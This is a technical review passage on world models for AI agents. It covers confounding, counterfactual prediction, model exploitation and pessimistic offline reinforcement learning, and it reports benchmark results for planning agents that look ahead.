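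Causal Compose did best in all three, but the true structure did worse than observed sequences on the airline tasks and barely better than no world model on ALFWorld. Causal Compose can't have beaten the true structure by having a more accurate graph. It also checks each action's prerequisites, blocks or revises actions, and feeds the results back to the agent, and these steps may account for much of the gain. In a separate test with the true structure, highlighting the current goal raised success from 45% to 75% without changing the graph.

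The tables for these tasks have no confidence intervals, and Song and Cai describe such results as diagnostic comparisons rather than precise rankings. If each agent attempted the 134 ALFWorld tasks once, the margin of error on the difference between two agents would be about 12 points, which is as large as the gap between Causal Compose and observed sequences.

### Can a model discover the confounder by itself?

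The 2020 paper on moving objects mentioned earlier has "unsupervised deconfounding" in its title, which means that a model infers hidden factors without labels. This is plausible for an object's mass or friction, because they stay the same throughout an episode and affect every collision. Several earlier movements are therefore proxies for the same hidden factor, and the model can use them to predict the next one.

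Nothing in the shop's log plays this role. Each fault has one action and one outcome, and the three worlds in the table above fit these records equally well. Training could lead a model with a hidden variable to any of them with the same loss, depending on the model's starting weights and built-in assumptions. Gasse and colleagues likewise note that when there are hidden confounders, the causal model generally cannot be recovered without experiments.

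A hidden variable that a model finds may improve its predictions without being the confounder, as the poor results of Madapathi's graph over learned variables suggest. An engineer can check by comparing the model's predictions with outcomes in randomised cases.

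## Can a world model say what would have happened instead?

A world model can predict what would have happened instead, but only with an assumption about how the same episode would have unfolded under another action. Neither a log nor a randomised experiment can fully check that assumption, because each episode shows the result of only one action. Without the assumption, the model can usually give only a range of possible answers.

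### Abduction, intervention and prediction

Unlike an interventional prediction, a counterfactual must also use what the outcome revealed about the episode.

Suppose the payment service takes 5 + d minutes to recover after a restart and 12 + d minutes if the engineer waits. The delay d depends on database conditions that nobody sees, and it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 minutes. On average, recovery takes 10 minutes after a restart and 17 after waiting. Last Tuesday an engineer restarted the service, and it took 14 minutes to recover. To find out how long it would have taken if she had waited, an analyst goes through three steps:

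1. *Abduction* infers the hidden circumstances from the outcome. Since 5 + d = 14, the delay was 9 minutes.
2. *Intervention* replaces the restart with waiting and keeps the delay at 9 minutes.
3. *Prediction* calculates the new outcome, which is 12 + 9 = 21 minutes.

The interventional prediction for waiting is 17 minutes. That is the right figure for the next fault, whose delay is still unknown, but it doesn't account for the evidence that Tuesday's delay was unusually long.

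Often the outcome doesn't reveal the hidden circumstances exactly, and abduction then gives each possibility a probability. Let u be the hidden circumstances, including chance events during the episode, and let y be the outcome that followed action a. The two predictions for another action a′ are:

Interventional: Σᵤ p(u | h) · p(s′ | h, a′, u)

Counterfactual: Σᵤ p(u | h, a, y) · p(s′ | h, a′, u)

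### Driving models that skip abduction

Some developers describe their driving world models as counterfactual simulators. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, argue that the usual way of running these models leaves out abduction. The model generates a continuation from the video up to a certain moment and a new path for the car, without receiving the rest of the recording. If another car pulled out of a side street a moment later, the generated video may show an empty road, which is plausible but isn't what the camera would have recorded in that episode.

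To measure the gap, Zhang and colleagues ran 186 cases in the driving simulator CARLA, three times each. The first run produced the recording. The second repeated the same traffic but had the car speed up, brake or stop, which gave the true counterfactual. In the third, the car followed the second run's path, but the other vehicle never made its move. A prediction scored 1 if it matched the second run and 0 if it matched the third. Two world models, Vista and DrivingWorld, averaged 0.38 and 0.31, so their videos looked more like the third run than the second.

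Zhang and colleagues then added the missing evidence. Their program estimated how far away each pixel in the rest of the recording was, then repositioned the pixels to show what a camera on the new path would have seen. The world model filled in the gaps. The scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. Almost all of the increase came from the repositioned pixels, which scored 0.68 and 0.67 before the world model filled any gaps.

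A further test with Vista varied the source of the evidence, using one frame at a time:

| Evidence added | Event score (higher is better) | Image error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.419 |
| Frame from the same moment | 0.66 | 0.225 |
| Frame from half a second earlier | 0.40 | 0.276 |
| Frame from a different case | 0.62 | 0.564 |

A frame from a different case with the same type of event produced nearly as high an event score as the correct frame, but a much less accurate image. A video can therefore get a high event score just because a similar vehicle appears in it.

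The predictions cover just one second, and the other vehicles follow a script. Over a longer period, a pedestrian might have stopped if the car had slowed, but this method would show the pedestrian walking on. Zhang and colleagues say that assessing liability would require traffic that reacts to the car.

### Why experiments do not settle the answer

The calculation for Tuesday assumed that the delay would have been the same if the engineer had waited. In *WhatIf*, Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) use two simple models to show that data on what follows each action can't confirm such an assumption. Let U be a random number from a bell curve centred on zero. In the first model, the outcome is U whichever of two actions a robot takes. In the second, it is U after one action and −U after the other.

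The bell curve is symmetric, so each action leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities in both models. Even an unlimited randomised experiment would give the same results under both. But suppose the robot takes the first action and the outcome is 2. Under the first model, the other action would also have led to 2, while under the second it would have led to −2.

The shop could face the same problem. Suppose d instead measures the progress of an automatic repair, which a restart has to undo, and waiting takes 22 − d minutes rather than 12 + d. Under both formulas, waiting takes between 12 and 22 minutes, with every value equally likely, so a trial can't show which formula is right. On Tuesday, when d was 9, waiting would have taken 21 minutes under the original formula, so the restart saved seven minutes. Under the new formula, waiting would have taken 13 minutes, so the restart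 added one.

The data don't show the *coupling*, which is how the outcomes of different actions are related within the same episode. A randomised trial gives the right distribution of outcomes for each action, but nobody can both restart the service and wait during the same fault, so the trial can't record both outcomes for that fault.

A better generative model doesn't settle what would have happened instead. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) considers a model that turns random noise into outcomes and can also work backwards from an outcome to the noise. A developer could recover the noise behind an observed outcome and reuse it to predict the result of a different action. But relabelling the noise separately for each action could change that prediction without changing how well the model fits the data.

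Yang and colleagues propose a system whose design determines the coupling. It infers hidden physical properties, such as mass and friction, from an episode and reuses them for every alternative action. Its training includes a check in which the system predicts the result of another action, infers the hidden properties from that prediction, and tries to recover the original outcome. This check can't establish the right coupling either. Both models in the example would pass it, since changing the sign of U twice restores the original number. Yang and colleagues describe experiments for the system but report no results.

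### Adding a predicted difference to the actual outcome

*Counterfactual World Models* takes its assumption from physics. In its main example, a boat chooses a heading while a hidden current pushes it. An ordinary world model predicts the boat's average position for each heading, μ(h,a). The paper estimates where another heading would have taken the boat by adding a predicted difference to its actual position:

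estimate = actual outcome + μ(h, a′) − μ(h, a)

For the original version of Tuesday's fault, this gives 14 + 17 − 10 = 21 minutes, and we don't need to work out d. The formula is exact if the hidden disturbance adds the same amount whatever the action, but it fails if the disturbance multiplies the outcome. For example, if a slow server doubled every recovery time, a typical restart would take 20 minutes instead of 10 and waiting would take 34 instead of 17, but the formula would give 20 + 17 − 10 = 27 minutes for waiting.

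For a boat, the assumption is approximately right over short periods, because the forces of the engine and the current add together at any instant. The heading changes the effect of the current only by taking the boat to a place where the current is different, which takes time. The paper proves that the squared error, as a share of the variation caused by the disturbance, shrinks with the square of the time step. It also proves that no method using the same data can guarantee a faster rate for all such systems.

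The method depends on seven assumptions:

| Assumption | Example where it holds | Example where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The logged actions depended only on what the model sees, plus independent randomness | An autopilot steers using the model's camera, with some random exploration | A skipper feels the current and steers against it |
| The log covers the actions in question | The boat has tried the full range of rudder positions | The autopilot never turned hard, and the question is about a hard turn |
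| The disturbance adds a force of its own | A current pushes a boat | A worn motor delivers only part of each command |
| Nothing collides or reaches a limit during the step | A robot arm moves freely through the air | A ball hits a wall |
| The step is short enough | A controller acts dozens of times a second | The prediction covers a long period |
| The model's input determines how the system responds to an action | Several frames show the boat's position and speed | One frame shows a fast-moving object |
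| The measurements tell different disturbances apart | The model uses positions | The model uses raw pixels |

The first two are the conditions described earlier, no unseen confounder and adequate coverage. If the log comes from the skipper, the ordinary world model misestimates the average effect of steering, and the error carries over to the counterfactual.

The researchers tested the method in simulators, where they could replay an event with a different action. In four of them, including a robot hand and a container of liquid, the ordinary world model explained 38% to 46% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes. When also given the actual outcome, the same model explained 86% to 96%. A predictor given the simulator's exact rules, but not the outcome, explained only about 50%. For an underwater vehicle, the method explained 90% to 94%, but it needed sixteen times as much data.

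A planner using the method was also tested on finding a command that would have reached a goal in the event that had just occurred. It found one in 35% to 69% of events, compared with 14% to 23% for a planner that had access to the simulator but not the outcome.

The method failed where the theory predicted it would. When a fault scaled the robot hand's commands, the corrected predictions explained at most 11% of the variation, compared with about 41% for the uncorrected predictions. In a task where a robot might or might not touch a block, using the outcome made predictions of the block's velocity worse, even when the averages were exact. The shop's restarts either work or fail, so they are probably more like the block task than the boat example.

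The tests drew the actions at random, so the first two assumptions held by design, and the researchers left logs like the skipper's for future work. A log can show some violations of the third assumption, such as outcomes that vary more after larger commands. It can't confirm the assumption, because outcomes can vary equally after both actions even when the assumption fails, as in the U and −U example. Confirming it requires knowledge of how the disturbance acts, a simulator, or trials in which the same disturbance lasts long enough to try two actions.

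### Reporting a range

If no such assumption is defensible, an analyst can report every answer that is compatible with the data. Rovai (2026), in *WorldKernel*, argues for this and gives an example in which an action raises the success rate from 50% to 70%. These happen to be the shop's true recovery rates for waiting and restarting. Suppose the service recovered after a restart, and the owner asks whether the restart was necessary. The first two columns below correspond to Rovai's two models, and the third is the opposite extreme. The numbers are per 1,000 faults:

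| | Restarts never hurt | The two outcomes are independent | Restarts hurt as often as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 500 | 350 | 200 |
| Recovers only after a restart | 200 | 350 | 500 |
| Recovers only after waiting | 0 | 150 | 300 |
| Recovers neither way | 300 | 150 | 0 |
| Successful restarts that were necessary | 29% | 50% | 71% |

A randomised trial would give 70% and 50% in all three cases, so the answer is a range from 29% to 71%, and more trials would not narrow that range.

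Rovai asked a language model the question five times, and it answered 40% each time. That figure is possible, but the data don't support it over any other figure in the range. Across 300 randomly generated systems, 28% of the language model's answers were impossible given the data. A calculation that assumed independence always gave a possible answer, but it was off by 18 percentage points on average. Rovai calculated the ranges from exact success rates, so they always contained the true answer. The shop, by contrast, would have to remove the confounding from its log and then estimate its rates.

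More facts about the episode can narrow the range. If the engineer recorded the fault as minor, the chance that a successful restart was necessary is between 11% and 22%, and if the fault was severe, it is between 60% and 100%. Knowledge of the system can also help. If restarts never hurt, the chance for all faults together is exactly 29%. In one of Rovai's tests, adding rules of this kind about some parts of a system narrowed the range for the whole system by 32% on average.

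In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) apply the same idea to sequences of decisions. They derive formulas for the range of each counterfactual transition probability, then look for the policy whose worst-case result is best. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also allows for errors in the estimated transition probabilities. Its method searches for policies that guarantee a chosen average return while changing as few of the original actions as possible.

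### Where the distinction matters

Incident reviews and questions of blame concern one episode, such as the restart after which several orders vanished. Yang and colleagues suggest calculating how much better the best alternative action would have done in the same circumstances. If the difference is zero, no available action would have avoided the failure. But the result also depends on the coupling, so a reviewer who relies on a single figure may blame the engineer for bad luck.

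With software, engineers can sometimes answer the question more directly. If they had a copy of the service from just before the restart, they could replay the episode and wait instead of restarting it. The replay would have to reproduce the requests that arrived afterwards and anything random that affected the orders.

The distinction can also matter when a developer adds the predicted results of actions that nobody took to old logs used for training. An algorithm that only averages these results over many episodes will learn the same thing from any coupling that fits the experiments, but one that picks the best action for each episode in hindsight may learn something different depending on the coupling. It may also reward a choice that succeeded only through luck the agent couldn't have foreseen.

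Interventional predictions are enough to choose the next action that maximises the average reward. In all three columns of the table, restarting fixes 200 more faults per 1,000 than waiting. Past outcomes still help if they reveal a condition that persists, but the history h already includes them. In a three-step planning test in *Counterfactual World Models*, using the observed error raised success rates from 4–25% to 11–51% when one fault lasted throughout, but made little difference when the disturbance changed at every step.

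The coupling matters again if the owner also wants to limit how often a new rule makes an individual case worse. Switching from always waiting to always restarting would turn a recovery into a failure in between 0% and 30% of faults, and a trial that measures only the two recovery rates can't narrow that range.

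## What goes wrong when an agent optimises against its own predictions?

An agent that picks the action with the best prediction will often pick one that its model overrates. This is called *model exploitation*, and it happens even without a hidden confounder. Suppose from here on that the shop chose its logged actions at random, so the model's only errors come from limited data and imperfect fitting. The search can still favour actions that look good only because of these errors, errors can build up over long plans, and training can reduce errors that don't matter for the decision.

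### Picking the best of many predictions

Suppose an agent compares ten repair plans, each of which would fix 60% of faults, and chooses the one with the highest prediction. The model's predictions are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The largest of ten such errors averages about 1.54 standard deviations, so the chosen plan will appear to fix about 75% of faults when it will actually fix 60%.

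The gap grows with the number of plans, averaging about 6 points with two plans, 15 with ten, 25 with a hundred and 32 with a thousand. If some plans are better than others, a longer search can find them, but the agent will still tend to overestimate the one it picks. Errors that all the plans share don't affect the choice. If the plans' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average gap with ten plans is about 11 points instead of 15.

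The search also favours actions with little data. Restarting the service works 70% of the time, and the model's error for it is about 2 points. Switching to the spare server works 50% of the time, but the engineers have rarely tried it, so the error is about 25 points. If the shop collected new logs and refitted the model many times, the spare server would have the higher predicted success rate about 21% of the time, and that rate would then average about 84%.

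A second model, fitted to separate records, gives a fairer estimate for the chosen action because its random errors did not affect the choice. The exploitability gap described earlier measures the problem directly, using results from trying the chosen policy in reality.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows that if no prediction is off by more than ε, the chosen action is at most 2ε worse than the best one. But ε has to cover the worst error among all the candidates, and that error tends to grow as the agent considers more of them.

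### Errors that grow with the length of the plan

If a model is right 99% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, about 90% of its 10-step rollouts will contain no error. The share falls to about 60% for 50 steps and 37% for 100. If the errors cluster in a few rollouts, a larger share will be error-free. But one error can lead to a state that is rare in the log, where the next prediction is less reliable.

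The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002, limits how much such errors can distort the value of a policy. In the form given by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, it is:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ · ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

V is the policy's real value and V̂ is its value in the model. Rewards are between 0 and 1. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count. ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward. ε_T is the largest error in the next-state probabilities, measured by adding up the absolute differences over all next states. If a model puts 1% of the probability on the wrong states, ε_T is 0.02, because the sum includes that 1% twice, once where it is missing and once where it was added.

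The reward term grows in proportion to the horizon, but the transition term grows with the square of the horizon. A longer plan has more steps at which the model can make a mistake, and each mistake has more time to affect later rewards.

The bound is loose for long horizons, especially when ε_T is larger than 1 − γ. It adds a new error at every step, even after the errors add up to more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the predicted distribution still overlaps with the real one. After t steps, the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ, which gives 60% after 50 steps for ε_T = 0.02, without assuming independent errors. Their bound is:

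|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

With ε_T = 0.02 and no error in the rewards, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Effective horizon | Largest possible value | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 50 steps | 50 | 24.5 | 16.4 |
| 100 steps | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

At 1,000 steps, the original bound allows an error ten times as large as the largest possible value, so it rules out no possible error. Lobel and Parr's bound is the lowest possible given the same information, but it describes an extreme case, such as a service that never fails paired with a model that predicts a 1% chance of permanent failure at each step. The same error per step does less harm if the model predicts that a failed service usually recovers.

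Both bounds also require a limit on the error for every state and every action the policy may take, and a log that lacks some of those actions can't provide one. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version of the bound that instead uses the average error on the logged data and adds a term for how much the new policy differs from the behaviour policy. An agent that optimises against the model usually increases that difference.

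### Finding the errors that did the damage

Many errors in a rollout are harmless. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find the harmful ones. In the paper's main example, an agent playing the video game Pong scored 21 in the ordinary game, which stood in for the world model. It scored 15 in a version that stood in for reality, where the screen went black at 15 steps. Only two of the blackouts, at steps 536 and 1,311, caused the lower score. The agent didn't lose any points from the first of these until about step 600.

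To find these steps, the method reruns the episode many times, replacing the real transitions with the model's at selected steps. It measures each step's contribution to the failure by its Shapley value, the average effect of switching that step across all combinations of the other steps. An episode of T steps has 2ᵀ combinations, so the method starts with large blocks of steps, drops those that make no difference and splits the rest. It found both blackouts in a 3,000-step episode with 156 reruns. A version without blocks failed at this length even with 5,000 reruns.

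The method works best when a few errors caused the damage and their effects don't cancel out. It also requires rerunning the environment with different transitions, which the shop could do only if it kept a copy of the service. Li, Lee and colleagues tested the method by altering simulators, so they haven't shown how well it works with a learned world model.

### When a better fit leads to worse decisions

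Training usually rewards a model for predicting everything in the logged data, whether or not it matters to the decision. This helps explain the objective mismatch mentioned earlier, which Lambert and colleagues named in 2020.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, give a formula that shows which errors matter:

value in the model − real value = γ · Σ [ average V(s′) in the model − average V(s′) in reality ]

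The sum runs over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model, with later steps discounted. V(s′) is the real value of the next state if the agent continues with the same policy. An error affects the policy's estimated value only if it changes the average of V(s′).

For example, suppose a restart brings the payment service back on server A in 45% of cases and on server B in another 45%, and loses all open orders in the remaining 10%. The owner doesn't care which server it uses. Recovery is worth 1 point, losing the orders costs 10, and waiting is worth 0. Here are two models of the restart:

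| | Server A | Server B | Orders lost | Extra training loss | Value of a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 45% | 45% | 10% | | −0.10 |
| Model 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.17 | −0.10 |
| Model 2 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.08 | +0.78 |

Model 2 fits the log better, but an agent that uses it will restart the service when it should wait. An agent that uses Model 1 will wait, even though that model is wrong about the servers.

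Value-aware training addresses this by penalising errors in the average value of the next state rather than in its probabilities, so Model 1 would score better. The related idea of value equivalence treats two models as interchangeable if they give the same values for the policies and goals in question. MuZero follows this approach. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) applies value-aware training to learning from a fixed log.

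Value-aware training makes the model depend on the goal, which loses one of the main advantages of a world model. If the owner later decides to keep traffic off server A, Model 1's predictions will lead to bad decisions. Value-aware training also needs an estimate of V, which may be wrong.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* goes further and drops the simulation. Its model predicts the final reward directly from the situation and the proposed action. For a plan of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the limits on how much worse the chosen action can be are:

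Simulate, then evaluate: 2 · ( min(1, H · ε_sim) + ε_eval )

Predict the reward directly: 2 · ε_w

Here ε_sim is the error per simulated step, ε_eval is the error in judging the result, and ε_w is the error of the direct prediction. The second limit doesn't include H, but direct prediction isn't always better, because ε_w may be larger for long tasks.

### Pessimism

The standard defence, called pessimism or conservatism, is to make the agent avoid actions whose results the model can't predict reliably. Two algorithms from 2020 do this in different ways.

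MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward:

1. Fit an ensemble of models to the log, each of which predicts an average and a spread for the next state and reward.
2. For each state and action, let u(s,a) be the largest spread that any of the models predicts.
3. Replace the reward with r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λ · u(s,a).
4. Start short rollouts from logged states, and train the policy on these and the log.

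In the earlier case, the model predicts 70% success for a restart and 84% for the spare server, with errors of 2 and 25 points. Using those errors as u and setting λ = 1 gives scores of 68 and 59, so the agent correctly chooses the restart.

If u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough, the learned policy π̂ satisfies:

real value of π̂ ≥ max over π of [ real value of π − 2λ · (total u along π's rollouts) ]

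The behaviour policy mostly stays where the model is accurate, so its penalty should be small, and π̂ should do about as well as the behaviour policy or better. In practice, Yu, Thomas and colleagues choose λ by hand and estimate u with the rule above, which doesn't guarantee that u is at least as large as the true error.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a cutoff instead of a gradual penalty:

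1. Fit a model to the log.
2. Mark a state and action as known if the model's error there is guaranteed to be at most α, and as unknown otherwise.
3. Add a state called HALT. Every unknown action leads to it, the agent can't leave it, and each step there has a reward of −κ.
4. Plan in this altered model.

The practical version of MOReL marks an action as unknown when the models in an ensemble disagree too much, and it ends the rollout if the policy takes that action. MOPO lets a policy take a risky step and return to familiar states.

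MOReL's guarantee limits how much worse the learned policy can be than the best possible one:

loss ≤ planning error + model error + 2R_max/(1 − γ) · E[γᵀ]

R_max is the largest possible reward, and T is the step at which the best policy would first take an unknown action. More data of the same kind reduces the model error but not the last term. If the best policy begins with an unknown action, this term is as large as the difference between the best and worst possible total rewards, so any policy would satisfy the guarantee. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from the log can do much better.

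### How the methods compare

Researchers usually test these methods on D4RL, a collection of logs from simulated robots. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. In the 2020 results, MOPO beat the same method without a penalty on 11 of 12 logs and had the highest score on 6. It did badly on logs from a single half-trained policy, scoring 18 on one of them, compared with 81 for a method that used no world model. Yu, Thomas and colleagues suspect that the actions in these logs varied too little.

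MOPO also used a log of a simulated cheetah running to learn a new task, jumping. It scored 4,017 on that task, while the best logged episode scored 1,809. MOReL had the best result in 12 of 20 tests, compared with 5 for the best earlier method.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, compare newer methods on 12 D4RL logs:

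| Method | World model | Pessimism | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | No | Yes | 61.6 |
| COMBO | Yes | Yes | 66.8 |
| RAMBO | Yes | Yes | 68.9 |
| MOPO | Yes | Yes | 70.3 |
| EDAC | No | Yes | 76.0 |
| MOBILE | Yes | Yes | 80.0 |
| NEUBAY | Yes | No | 80.1 |
| VIPO | Yes | Yes | 83.6 |

NEUBAY is Ni, Derman and colleagues' own method. The best methods with a world model now outperform MOPO by 10 points or more, but EDAC, which has no world model, comes close. Two papers from 2026, *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* and *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also each claim that their own method has the best D4RL results among those compared.

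These scores probably overstate what the shop could expect. Ni, Derman and colleagues chose some settings for each log by testing the finished policies in the real environment, which they say is common practice. A shop that has only a log can't do that. The results also may not carry over to other tasks. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026), MOPO had almost no success on a different set of movement tasks, even after the researchers tried six penalty strengths.

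### What pessimism costs when the log is narrow

A pessimistic agent can get stuck repeating the choices of whoever produced the log. Ni, Derman and colleagues show this with a choice between two slot machines. The log contains only plays on the first machine, which pays out half the time. The models in the ensemble make similar predictions for this machine and widely different ones for the other. If the penalty for this difference is large enough, the agent will always choose the first machine, even if the second always pays out.

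They compare this with an agent that has no penalty and learns to do well on average across all the models in the ensemble. It tries the second machine a few times, then keeps using whichever looks better. The agent loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains much more if it's better. This approach works only when the agent can act repeatedly and a bad result would do little harm. The shop's agent could try waiting during a minor fault, but it shouldn't delete a database as a test.

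NEUBAY applies the idea to the robot tasks. It uses 100 models and ends a rollout when their disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the log. Its rollouts often last 64 to 512 steps. Errors build up over that many steps, but a longer rollout gives less weight to the estimate of all later rewards at its end, which tends to be much too high without a penalty.

In tests on 33 logs, NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality logs and 5 of 7 medium-quality logs with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality logs with narrow coverage. Adding a penalty raised its score on one of these narrow-coverage logs from 54 to 106. Across the 12 logs in the table, a strong penalty lowered its average score from 80 to 57, while a weak one made almost no difference.

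Whether pessimism helps with a narrow log therefore depends partly on how good the behaviour policy was. Staying close to the logged choices is fairly safe if skilled engineers made them, but if a bad script did, a pessimistic agent may repeat the script's mistakes. A stronger penalty can also make the model's estimates more accurate without improving the policy. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a stronger penalty brought the predicted rewards for a simulated four-legged robot closer to those in the simulator but also lowered the predictions.

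Pessimism also does not protect against confounding. The models in an ensemble fitted to the shop's original log would all predict nearly the same wrong recovery rates, so the penalties would be small.

### Plans that depend on other people

Predictions can also fail because the result depends on what other people decide. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* using Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write orders in secret and carry them out at the same time. Language models had to predict the next board from the current one and the players' orders. A program called the engine applied the rules to supply the correct result.

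The models learned the game's rules well but were poor at predicting what the players would do. After training on 320,000 examples, the larger of two fine-tuned models predicted the whole board correctly 94% of the time when given every player's orders, but only 24% of the time when given just one player's. With 20,000 examples, the figures were 65% and 21%, so more data helped mainly with the rules.

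Ni, Liu and colleagues then had an existing game-playing program, DipNet, play ten phases from each of 500 positions. It succeeded if it ended with at least as many supply centres (the territories that players compete for) as it started with. DipNet played once in the engine and once inside each language model, and the researchers replayed its orders from the second game in the engine. In the engine itself, it succeeded in 65% of games. These are the results for two of the models, the first of them trained on 20,000 examples:

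| Language model | Other players' orders | Success inside the model | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Hidden | 83% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Given | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-6-Sol, not fine-tuned | Hidden | 84% | 40% |
| GPT-6-Sol, not fine-tuned | Given | 41% | 41% |

With the other orders hidden, the plans succeeded 61% to 84% of the time inside the study's four models, but only 38% to 42% of the time when replayed in the engine. Part of this drop occurred because DipNet's orders were fixed in advance in the replay, so it couldn't respond when the board changed unexpectedly. An agent that replans after every move should see a smaller drop. But most of the models also made the game too easy. When DipNet could respond in both settings, it succeeded in up to 84% of games inside the models, compared with 65% in the engine.

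In another test, DipNet proposed several sets of orders at each movement phase, and the agent carried out the set with the best predicted board. When the model received the opponents' actual orders, choosing among ten candidates worked nearly as well with the best-trained small model as with the engine. When the model didn't receive those orders, the agent gained almost nothing. As the number of candidates rose to 32, the predicted gain kept growing but the real gain did not, as in the example of the ten repair plans.

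A real player never knows the opponents' orders in advance, so the good results show what the model lacks rather than what an agent can achieve with it. Ni, Liu and colleagues recommend planning against a range of possible moves by the other players instead of a single prediction. All the opponents they tested against were copies of DipNet, so the effect may be larger or smaller against people.

Games played inside the model were still useful for training. A policy trained on 1,000 successful games from the engine succeeded in 47.5% of 200 test games, compared with 43% for one trained on 1,000 successful games from the model. A policy trained on both sets succeeded in 53.5%, about the same as the 54% for one trained on 2,000 engine games. The policies learned by copying orders that DipNet chose, but the model's optimistic errors could still affect which boards DipNet faced and which games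 counted as successes.

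## Do agents do their tasks better when they can look ahead?

Agents with a world model have completed more tasks in some tests and fewer in others. The largest gains below come from an agent trained to use predictions. Agents without such training often did slightly worse when they could look ahead, even with a perfectly accurate simulator.

### Reported gains

Two early systems let agents look ahead on websites: WebDreamer, by Gu, Zhang and colleagues, and the one in *Web Agents with World Models*, by Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024). Both use a language model to predict how a page would respond to an action, and both outperformed agents that acted without simulating. Planning with a learned model has also worked on physical machines, as when V-JEPA 2, described earlier, picked up and placed objects with real robot arms.

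Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine-then-Plan*, present an agent that decides at each step how far to look ahead. Its world model is a language model fine-tuned on expert runs and on the agent's own attempts. Each decision has three stages:

1. The agent chooses a number of steps, K. This can be zero for a routine action and at most 3 to 8, depending on the environment.
2. The agent proposes an action and the world model predicts the result, and they repeat this for K steps.
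3. The agent reviews the rollout for progress and problems, then chooses its real action.

One version uses an ordinary language model as the agent. In the other, the agent first learns from expert examples and then practises by reinforcement learning, with a small penalty for every step it looks ahead:

reward = environment's reward − λ_K · K − λ_step

These are the success rates with Qwen3-8B as the agent:

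| Method | ALFWorld | SciWorld, new tasks | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (no lookahead) | 19.3% | 8.6% | 18.6% | 26% |
| RAP (tree search with a language model) | 28.6% | 27.1% | 12.4% | 28% |
| Imagine-then-Plan, untrained agent | 41.4% | 19.9% | 25.3% | 35% |
| Imitation of experts (no lookahead) | 70.7% | 49.7% | 52.3% | 42% |
| Imagine-then-Plan, trained agent | 88.6% | 57.0% | 68.1% | 68% |

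### How much of the gain comes from looking ahead?

Lookahead takes extra computing, which an agent could use in other ways. Liu and colleagues therefore gave agents without a world model a similar amount of computing on ALFWorld. The best alternative was to propose several actions and pick one, which scored 36.4% with an untrained agent and 78.1% with a trained one. Imagine-then-Plan scored 5 points higher with the untrained agent and 10 points higher with the trained one. With 140 test tasks, the margins of error on these differences are about 11 and 9 points, so only the lead with the trained agent is too large for chance to explain easily.

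Most of that lead depends on the reinforcement learning. Without it, the trained agent's success fell to 71.4% on ALFWorld, about the same as plain imitation. On SciWorld's familiar and new tasks together, it fell from 59.7% to 46.0%, while imitation reached about 54%. The imitation agent had no reinforcement learning, so the table probably overstates how much lookahead itself adds. VAGEN, another method that uses reinforcement learning, reached 78.9% on ALFWorld after Liu and colleagues adapted it to text. A cleaner test would give an agent without a world model the same reinforcement learning.

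Looking further ahead helped only up to a point. The world model's predictions became less accurate with each step, and when the agent always looked the same number of steps ahead, success peaked at three. Letting the agent choose how far to look gave higher success with less computation. The world model also had to fit the environment. With an untrained agent, small models fine-tuned for the task worked better as world models than the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2.

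The trained agent took a median of 14 seconds per decision, about 8 of them for the rollout, and one decision in twenty took more than 32 seconds. Training the world model and the agent took roughly 60 hours of GPU time in total.

### Agents with a perfect simulator

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, eliminated prediction error by using an exact copy of the environment as the simulator. An agent could try an action in the copy without affecting the original. They tested nine models, all of which process both images and text, on four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake, finding a place in a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

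| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without simulator | Success with optional simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
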